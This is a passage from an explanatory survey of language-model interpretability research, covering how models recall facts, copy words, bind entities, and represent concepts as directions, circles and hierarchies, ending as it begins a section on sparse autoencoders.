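2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one stored vector, at one position and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that MLPs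 recall facts about a subject while processing the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the copying by stopping the final position from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is in downtown", in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the kind of fact needed before it receives information about the subject.

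They also read the vector at the end of the name with the logit lens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced this share by about 88%. The top tokens can also include some that aren't facts about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they include "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

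So far, this could be a cluster of words that often occur together, which is all that Quattrociocchi and colleagues think a model has. It is harder to explain in that way how attention then retrieves the answer. In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, the right answer was the top token in some attention layer's output at the final position, though it ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name. Attention must therefore have selected one item from many, and which item it selected depended on the rest of the prompt.

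### What later work changed

Later studies have mostly confirmed the role of a name's last token, but they differ from the original account on how the facts get there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on several families of models. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence on Qwen is somewhat mixed. Restoring attention outputs had a large effect, but holding the same outputs in their noisy state barely reduced it, so the paper's conclusion also relies on a third kind of intervention.

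Causal tracing also doesn't show that a fact is stored in only one place in the weights. Geva and colleagues cite Hase and others, who changed facts by editing weights outside the places such methods identify. The subject's name is also only one source of the answer. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) describe a newer consensus that several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the final position, add their contributions together. Their probes identified which of five relations, such as parent and child, a model was about to complete. Accuracy was about 90% with the full output of each attention head, but about 65% with only the part that came from the last token of the subject's name.

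Many facts also change over time. The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" could be Real Madrid or Juventus, depending on the year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models prompts that began with a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They took the vector at the end of the name from a run with one year and put it into a run with another. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's answer, and hardly changed the scores of answers for other years. A general component for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. The vector represented something like Ronaldo in 2010, a concept that has no token of its own.

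The final position also received information directly from the year, and MLPs in the upper layers used it to favor one answer. The effects of the two routes were roughly additive. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about offices held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. This route works only when the year comes before the name, because a name can't receive information from later tokens.

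Facts may gather at the last token only because that restriction makes it the first place where the whole name is available. Researchers can check this with masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. Every position in these models can receive information from both directions, so the first token of a name could store the fact as well as the last. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) nevertheless found the same early site, at the last token of the subject, in all four models it traced. In one such model, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the fact stays at the subject until about layer 24, then moves to the blank over the next four layers.

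### Copying tokens and copying words

If a model stores a whole word at the word's last token, later positions should be able to fetch the word in one step. Researchers already knew about *induction heads*, attention heads that copy repeated text one token at a time. When a sequence starts to repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy larger units.

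The test prompt was a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appeared again, followed by "w". A second version had different random tokens in place of the whole first half, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers took the output of one head at a time from the first version, inserted it into the second at the position just before the final "w", and measured the probability of "ax" after that "w". A head that carries only the next token would raise the probability of "w" and have no effect on "ax". Some heads raised the probability of "ax", and their effect was at least three times the largest effect any head had on the second token of a random sequence.

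Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to copy the word, its token induction heads attend to "window", while its concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the representation of the whole word should be.

To find out what concept heads and token heads each contribute, the researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over unrelated text. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating lists of words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy ordinary English words when either set was replaced, as expected if it can copy them in both ways.

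Removing 32 token heads made the model paraphrase passages it was asked to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the passage. Asked to copy a Python loop, Llama 3 8B wrote a one-line expression instead. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot". These errors change the wording but mostly keep the meaning, whereas a model that could copy only tokens should make spelling errors when copying fails. The separation between copying tokens and copying meaning was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on far less text, and weaker for words that are single tokens.

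To test what the concept heads carry, the researchers gave a model one prompt to translate a word from Spanish to Italian and another to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first run into the second. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had transferred the meaning but neither the spelling nor the language. Another set, called function vector heads, transferred the output language instead. Copying their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English. The two sets overlap, since in each Llama model the same head ranked first in both.

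The vector at a word's last token holds both spelling and meaning, and concept heads and token heads can be used to separate the two. A head's weights determine which part of a vector it reads and what it writes. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the relevant weights of 80 concept heads to make a filter for meaning, and did the same with token heads to make one for spelling. After vectors from Llama 2 7B went through the meaning filter, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was nearest to "Beijing", and sums of this kind were right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unfiltered vectors. The spelling filter worked better for sums such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance". Each filter needed only about 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. However, the nearest word was chosen only from the other words in the same task, and the experiment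 covered a single model.

### A sentence at its full stop

A full stop has almost no content of its own, but it is the first position that can receive information from the whole sentence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of the sentence can be recovered from the vector at the full stop. They took this vector from seven open models, at five depths, and trained a small separate transformer to write out the preceding text from it alone.

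A decoder reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" without error from the vector at a punctuation mark, whichever model and layer the vector came from. It usually got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly right. For sentences of varying structure, it usually got more than 50% right, counting a single wrong word as failure. The vocabulary was small, with 80 nouns and 16 verbs in the simple sentences, but the vector clearly contains several words and their order.

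A model can't record the order of words in a sentence just by adding up one vector per word. If the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The sum identifies the animals but not which one is chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

One solution is to combine each word, or *filler*, with a vector for its *role* before adding. The combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with cats' numbers in the first column and dogs' in the second, and "dogs chase cats" gives the same grid with the columns exchanged. The general formula is

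E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, and W and b turn the grid into a vector of the right size. With less tidy role vectors, no word has a column to itself, but a simple linear step can still recover which filler has which role.

DISCOVER, a method from McCoy and colleagues, fits this formula to a network's real vectors. A researcher proposes a set of roles, and DISCOVER learns the values of f, r, W and b that bring the formula closest to those vectors. The researcher tests the fit by replacing the real vectors with the formula's and checking whether the network's output is still correct. For full stops, this worked very well when the roles were positions counted from both ends of the sentence, and clearly less well when they were grammatical functions. A sceptic could fairly argue that a full stop just stores an ordered list of tokens, in an unexpected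 place.

The experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, are harder to dismiss in that way. The tasks were arithmetic, logic, Python and three grammatical exercises, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of each prompt, at every layer, with vectors from the formula, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. This result required roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". In the best version, every position recorded all the earlier tokens as well as its own.

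They then edited single terms. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the term for "polite" as the subject's. GPT-OSS then continued the text as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and the 31 kinds of edit they tried worked 90% of the time on average. A word's role can therefore usually be changed without changing other concepts, at least in short sentences built from templates.

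The edits also show that a word's identity stays largely at its own token, while its place in the structure is spread across the text. Editing the vector at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace it with another word, but moving a word to a new role required editing later positions too.

A model might do all this by learning a separate vector for every combination, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object". To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to some combinations and tested it on others. It predicted the held-out combinations much better than chance in nearly every case, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. Such predictions would be impossible if the vectors for different combinations had nothing in common.

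The structure is only approximate. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the small transformer recovered 71% of the complex sentences from the real full-stop vectors but 96% from the formula's imitations, which suggests that the real vectors follow the same pattern with some noise. The formula also doesn't explain how the network computes these vectors, and vectors with this structure don't guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues describe earlier networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as a subject, and which often made errors when it was an object.

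### Who loves what

Binding matters most when a text introduces facts that the model can't have learned in training. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" only if it has connected Ann to pie.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach matching vectors, or *binding IDs*, to things that belong together. In a text about a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" would share one ID, and "blue" and "circle" another. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) linked binding to the order in which a text mentions things, and located a part of the activations that mainly encodes this order. On this view, if a text pairs people with foods they love and pie is in the second pair, a model answers "Who loves pie?" by finding pie's position and fetching the name from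 the same pair.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the answer. They compared two texts, each ending in a question:

- In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves.
- In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

They copied the vector at the final position of the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The result depends on what that vector contains:

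| Content of the copied vector | Answer it would produce in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

All three answers occurred. With 20 groups of items in the text, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for the middle groups. The position signal was blurred in the middle, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right one. The name and the pointer are more precise and made up for some of the blur.

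The pointer gets around a limit of the architecture. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because tea comes later, so a search for "the name that goes with tea" would find nothing there. To confirm that the model was using a pointer and not the finished answer, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first. The copied vector then did not produce "cod", but the vector copied one layer later, after retrieval, did.

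A formula combining all three signals matched the probabilities of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely. The same mixture of signals appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

Binding is therefore a matter of degree. Feng and Steinhardt found that binding IDs lie in a continuous space, and that the distance between two of them determines how well a model can tell them apart. Binding by position also becomes less precise in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the text, except for the first group. They suggest this as a cause of the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of information far from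 either end of a long text.

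## Concepts as directions, and the geometry of categories

When McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" from one noun to another, they subtracted one vector and added another. This works only if the vector at a position is roughly the sum of separate contributions from each concept. Much research on concepts in language models relies on the same idea, known as the *linear representation hypothesis*, that models represent concepts as directions.

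The hypothesis is popular but loosely stated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from 16 by the end of 2023. The strong version holds that a model represents every feature linearly, so a single counterexample would refute it. Most papers claim only that a model represents some features linearly, which no counterexample can refute, because a defender can reply that the feature wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers make the claim about one concept at a time, for a given model, layer and set of texts. Researchers would also specify whether they mean that the activation contains the concept or that the model uses it.

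### A direction from two averages

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take a *difference of means*. Suppose a model's activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and a researcher recorded six of them, three from texts about spiders and three from other texts. (The numbers are invented.)

| Text | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spiders | (4, 2, 3) | 5.33 |
| Spiders | (2, 3, 4) | 5.00 |
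| Spiders | (3, 1, 5) | 5.67 |
| Other | (1, 0, 3) | 2.67 |
| Other | (2, 1, 1) | 2.33 |
| Other | (0, 2, 2) | 2.00 |

The average activation is (3, 2, 4) for the spider texts and (1, 1, 2) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives d = (2, 1, 2). Dividing d by its length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the direction v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The reading for each text is the dot product of its activation with v.

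Suppose a new text produces the activation (3, 3, 2). Its reading is 2 + 1 + 1.33 = 4.33. The average readings of the two groups are 5.33 and 2.33, with a midpoint of 3.83, so the new text falls on the spider side. Its reading is two-thirds of the way from the lower average to the higher one, which might mean that the text mentions spiders only in passing. The researcher can also use d to change an activation. Adding d to (1, 0, 3) gives (3, 1, 5), which matches one of the spider activations, and the researcher can then check whether the model starts writing about spiders.

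The direction depends on the choice of texts. If all the spider texts were frightening and the others weren't, d would be partly a direction for fear. Researchers therefore try to choose texts that differ only in the concept they are studying, or average over many texts. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found vectors for 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over a set of stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main axes were how pleasant and how intense an emotion is.

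### Reading a concept and changing it

Finding a direction that indicates a concept is different from finding one that changes it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the two are related at a model's last layer. The paper defines a concept as anything that can vary on its own. For example, a text can switch from describing a man to describing a woman without changing language. Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" differ only in this respect.

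Let λ be the vector at the final position, and γ(y) the column of the unembedding matrix for the word y. The word's score is the dot product λ · γ(y), so the softmax formula gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences queen − king and woman − man point in the same direction, that direction gives the log odds for both pairs, up to a scale factor. A researcher can use it to read the concept from λ.

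To change the concept, the researcher adds a vector u to λ, which raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by u · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). But u should not affect other concepts, such as whether the word starts with a capital letter, so it must be perpendicular to γ(King) − γ(king). Suppose that gender pairs differ by (1, 0) and capitalisation pairs by (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the log odds of the feminine word by 1, but also raises the log odds of a capital letter by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the log odds of the feminine word by 0.8 and doesn't affect capitalisation. In these coordinates, the best direction for changing gender, (0.8, −0.6), therefore differs from the best direction for reading it, (1, 0).

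Park and colleagues proved that, in suitable coordinates, the two directions coincide and concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They chose coordinates by *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. Some choice is necessary because training doesn't determine the angles. Stretching the unembedding vectors along some axis and shrinking λ to match would change the angles but leave every probability the same. Whether two concepts are at right angles therefore depends on the coordinates. For a similar reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, each with its own rule for when two representations count as equivalent.

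Park and colleagues also tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including plurals, capital cities and translation from English to French. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between this pair's vectors pointed the same way. The match was much closer than for random pairs in every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish also distinguished random Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

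After the last layer, the model only multiplies by the unembedding matrix, so if the word pairs line up, the formula above guarantees the last result, that adding the vector shifts the odds. The experiment shows that the model's vocabulary is arranged in an orderly way, but not that the earlier layers compute with these directions. It also covers only words that are single tokens.

Other studies give mixed evidence about earlier layers. Lee and colleagues recount one study of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The first probes had failed because they tested for the wrong concept. But some relations seem to have no linear form. In GPT-J and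 OLMo 7B, another group could use a linear formula to predict a capital's vector from its country's, but not a chief executive's vector from the company's. They found that a relation tends to become linear when its two terms often appear together in the training data.

### More directions than dimensions

If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model with 4,096 dimensions could represent only 4,096 concepts. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, models avoid this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Researchers still dispute whether models do this, but the geometry that would allow it is well understood.

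Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of many small products, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel out. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calculates that in n dimensions the cosine has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for n = 4,096. In that space, 100,000 random directions would form about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1, so nearly all the angles would be within 6 degrees of a right angle. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

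The cost is *interference*. Suppose an activation is the sum f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where each v is the unit vector for a concept and each f is its strength. The reading for the first concept is then

f₁ + f₂(v₂ · v₁) + f₃(v₃ · v₁) + …

Every term after f₁ is error. If 100 other concepts are present at strength 1, each adds a random error of about 0.016, and together they produce a typical error of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. It is still easy to tell whether the first concept is present at strength 1 or absent. With 1,000 others present, the typical error is 0.49, and the two cases are often confused. A model can therefore hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few of them occur in any one text, which seems plausible because few texts mention, for example, both spiders and tax law.

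Because of the same overlap, adding a strong spider vector would also slightly change the readings for thousands of other concepts. If superposition is correct, concepts are only approximately separable in the second of the three senses set out earlier, and a small change to one concept disturbs the others less than a large change does.

### Animals, birds and dogs

Gender has word pairs, but "animal" doesn't, since no word means the same as "dog" except for not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such categories. They looked for a vector that makes animal words more likely as a group without changing the relative odds of "dog" and "cat". If it also changed those odds, it would represent something besides being an animal. By the formula for log odds, this requires every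 animal word to have the same dot product with the vector. The words for everything else also share one value, which the researchers set to zero by moving the origin.

For example, if the vocabulary contains only owl = (2, 0, 0), dog = (0, 2, 0) and car = (0, 0, 2), the vector for "bird" is (2, 0, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (0, 2, 0). The vector for "animal" is (1, 1, 0), which has a dot product of 2 with both "owl" and "dog" and 0 with "car". The step from "animal" to "bird", (1, −1, 0), and the step from "bird" to "mammal", (−2, 2, 0), are both perpendicular to the animal vector.

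Park and colleagues proved that these right angles occur in any hierarchy whose concepts have such vectors. To get from "animal" to "bird", the model adds a refinement that leaves the animal part unchanged. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, as a solid shape, or *polytope*, with one member at each corner.

They tested the theory with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B, and estimated each category's vector from some of its words. They then took readings for the remaining words, which the theory predicts will be 1 for members of the category and 0 for all other words. For nouns, the average readings were close to both predictions, but not when the researchers shuffled the vectors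 among the words. The right angles also appeared, at least approximately, and the results for Llama 3 8B were largely the same.

But the right angles would have appeared anyway. In the small vocabulary above, nothing depends on owls and dogs being animals. The meaningless category "owl or car" has the vector (1, 0, 1), and the step from there to "owl" is (1, 0, −1), which is also perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports what happened when its authors ran the original code on other material:

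- Five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, also produced right angles and polytopes.
- "Joy" came out perpendicular to "sadness", although opposites should point in opposite directions.
- Even random, untrained word vectors gave the same shapes for animals.

They explain that whitening pushes all the word vectors towards being perpendicular to each other. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so the vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but in a space that large they are nearly perpendicular. The polytopes are no more informative, because a few random points in a space of many dimensions almost always form the corners of a solid.

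This criticism doesn't account for the readings for the held-out words. If all word vectors were perpendicular, an animal vector estimated from "owl" alone would give "dog" a reading of 0. In Gemma 2B, words left out of the estimate had readings near 1, so the words in a category do share a component. These readings are better evidence for a concept of "animal" than the angles are.

This geometry doesn't seem to match human categories in every respect. An ideal vector for "bird" would make a penguin exactly as much a bird as a robin, whereas people consistently rate the robin as the better example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared the word vectors of a range of models with classic psychological data on how people categorise words. Groups of similar vectors broadly matched the human categories. Within a category, however, the words closest to the category's name were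 often not the ones people considered most typical. We would expect roughly this result from an ideal vector, although random variation in the word vectors could have the same effect.

### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a line. If a model placed the days of the week along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need at least two dimensions. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into features that can vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into features that usually appear one at a time, like dog breeds in a text. Using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a learned list of directions, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent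 the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way.

They tested whether models use these circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 possible questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them for this arithmetic. Mistral and Llama did no better than chance on the same arithmetic without days or months, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

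If a number a from 0 to 6 stands for the day, its place on the circle is

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

and each day is about 51 degrees further round than the one before. The researchers located this circle in the activation at the day's name. They then moved the activation from the point for one day to the point for another, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Two numbers were therefore nearly enough to tell the model which day the question was about.

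The circle is also continuous. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside or outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. "Monday" therefore fails the all-or-none test, because it is one region of a circle that also contains intermediate times.

These results refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis if it requires each feature to have exactly one direction. But a circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, and Engels and colleagues consider it linear in this wider sense. They found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

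Numbers often lie on curves too. Claude's count of the characters in a line is one case, and Lee and colleagues list others, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit sums in three models and for the chemical elements in Llama 3 70B. Their most extreme example is from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Some of these networks record a token's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction, so different positions form layers like those of an onion.

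### Why prediction would produce this geometry

One explanation is that the geometry comes from word statistics. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from word2vec, an older method that gives words similar vectors if they appear near each other more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They assumed that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, and found this to be true on average. In their example of living things, the measure of co-occurrence fell by about 70% with each step through the hierarchy.

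A simplified version with four words shows what follows. Suppose the similarity of a word to itself is 1. The similarity is 0.3 between "flower" and "tree" and between "bird" and "fish", and 0.1 between any plant and any animal. The main axes of the word vectors are then the eigenvectors of the table of similarities, and the eigenvalues show how much the words vary along each axis:

| Axis | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
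|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

Broad divisions come before narrow ones, even though the method is given no information about categories. Nava and Wyart proved this for larger hierarchies. They then checked it on thousands of small hierarchies from WordNet, and both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did. Vectors built only from the theoretical co-occurrences also reproduced the near right angles that Park and colleagues had found. Related theories derive other shapes in the same way. If a word's co-occurrences depend on a yes-or-no attribute such as gender, the result is the analogy of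 "king" and "queen", and if they depend on something continuous, such as the time of year, the result is a circle or another smooth curve.

This partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who hold that a concept in a model is only a cluster of words that often occur together. The arrangement may well come from co-occurrence, but it contains more than a list of which words occur together, since it includes an axis that separates plants from animals and a circle on which a model can add days. The theory also covers only fixed word vectors, and it doesn't deal with words that have several meanings or explain how a transformer's layers use context to choose between them.

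A second kind of theory starts from next-token prediction itself. One example is the derivation in *Concept Component Analysis*, described earlier, in which activations are a mixture of estimates for each concept. Besides its assumption about how text arises, it needs three conditions:

1. The vocabulary must have enough variety for the differences between its unembedding vectors to span the whole space.
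2. The text so far must almost completely determine the value of every concept.
3. Exchanging one possible next token for another must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The first condition is easy to satisfy, but the second is much more demanding. After "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader still doesn't know which kind of bat it is, and the theory is least reliable in ambiguous cases like this. Like the proofs by Park and colleagues, the result concerns the vector that the unembedding matrix acts on, so it doesn't cover the middle layers. It also doesn't identify the concepts. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many different mixtures produce the same activation, and *Concept Component Analysis* has to assume that only a few concepts are active at once in order to choose between them.

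*I Predict Therefore I Am* reaches a similar result without requiring that the concepts be exactly recoverable from the text, and reports supporting tests on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. It, too, assumes that hidden concepts generate text.

According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, researchers have also proved that under certain conditions, either all networks with the same output probabilities have a given linear property or none of them do. Under those conditions, if two networks produce the same probabilities by different means, it can't be that one has linear concepts and the other doesn't.

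### How a concept forms across the layers

The theory is about the last layer, but the evidence is usually clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for sentiment work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. A study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

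Henry followed seven concepts, including negation, causation and sentiment, through every layer of 35 models from eight families. At each layer, he took the difference of means and measured how well it separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The separation often rose and fell several times across the layers. The direction also kept turning while the concept was forming, so a vector from one layer may not be the right one to use a few layers later.

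He had predicted that removing a concept would have the greatest effect midway through one of these regions, but the results didn't support this. In some models the choice of layer made no difference, apparently because those models encode the concept redundantly. The second version of the paper retracts some claims from the first, so others need to confirm its detailed figures.

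## Sparse autoencoders and the attempt to list a model's concepts

In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose a concept, such as sentiment or the days of the week, and looked for it in the activations. That approach can't reveal a concept nobody thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a long list of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. If the list were complete and came out the same every time, it would be an inventory of the model's concepts.

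### How the method works

The method assumes superposition, with only a few of a model's many features present in any one text. The autoencoder therefore tries to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a list that is usually much longer than the activation itself. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder takes the activation x, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a constant c:

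f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Each number in f is the strength of one entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the strengths are zero, and f is the *sparse code*. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, plus another constant b:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the directions and the other weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

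The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the entries, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild an activation from thousands of entries, each of which could be meaningless. Each direction has a length of 1, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

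Suppose each of a model's activation vectors has two numbers, and the list has three directions: (1, 0) for spiders, (−0.6, 0.8) for cooking and (−0.6, −0.8) for tax law. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions to compute its readings, the constants are zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Text | Activation | Strengths (spiders, cookery, tax) | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
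| Cookery | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Cooking spiders | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | (0.32, 0.64) | 1.15 + 0.16 = 1.31 |

In the third row, interference between the two directions lowers both readings, so the rebuilt activation is too short. This matters less in a real model, where directions can be nearly perpendicular. The autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small used about 35 to 44 entries at a time on average, from lists of 768 to 98,304.

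Even in the first row, a strength of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss than 2, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. This kind of penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a concept is present. Newer TopK designs drop the penalty, keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. In both designs, the method itself produces the zeros, so an entry that switches cleanly on and off is not evidence that the model's own concept is all-or-none.

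Papers often call the entries "features", which suggests that they belong to the model. Leask and colleagues call them *latents* because it is still an open question whether each one matches a feature of the model.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

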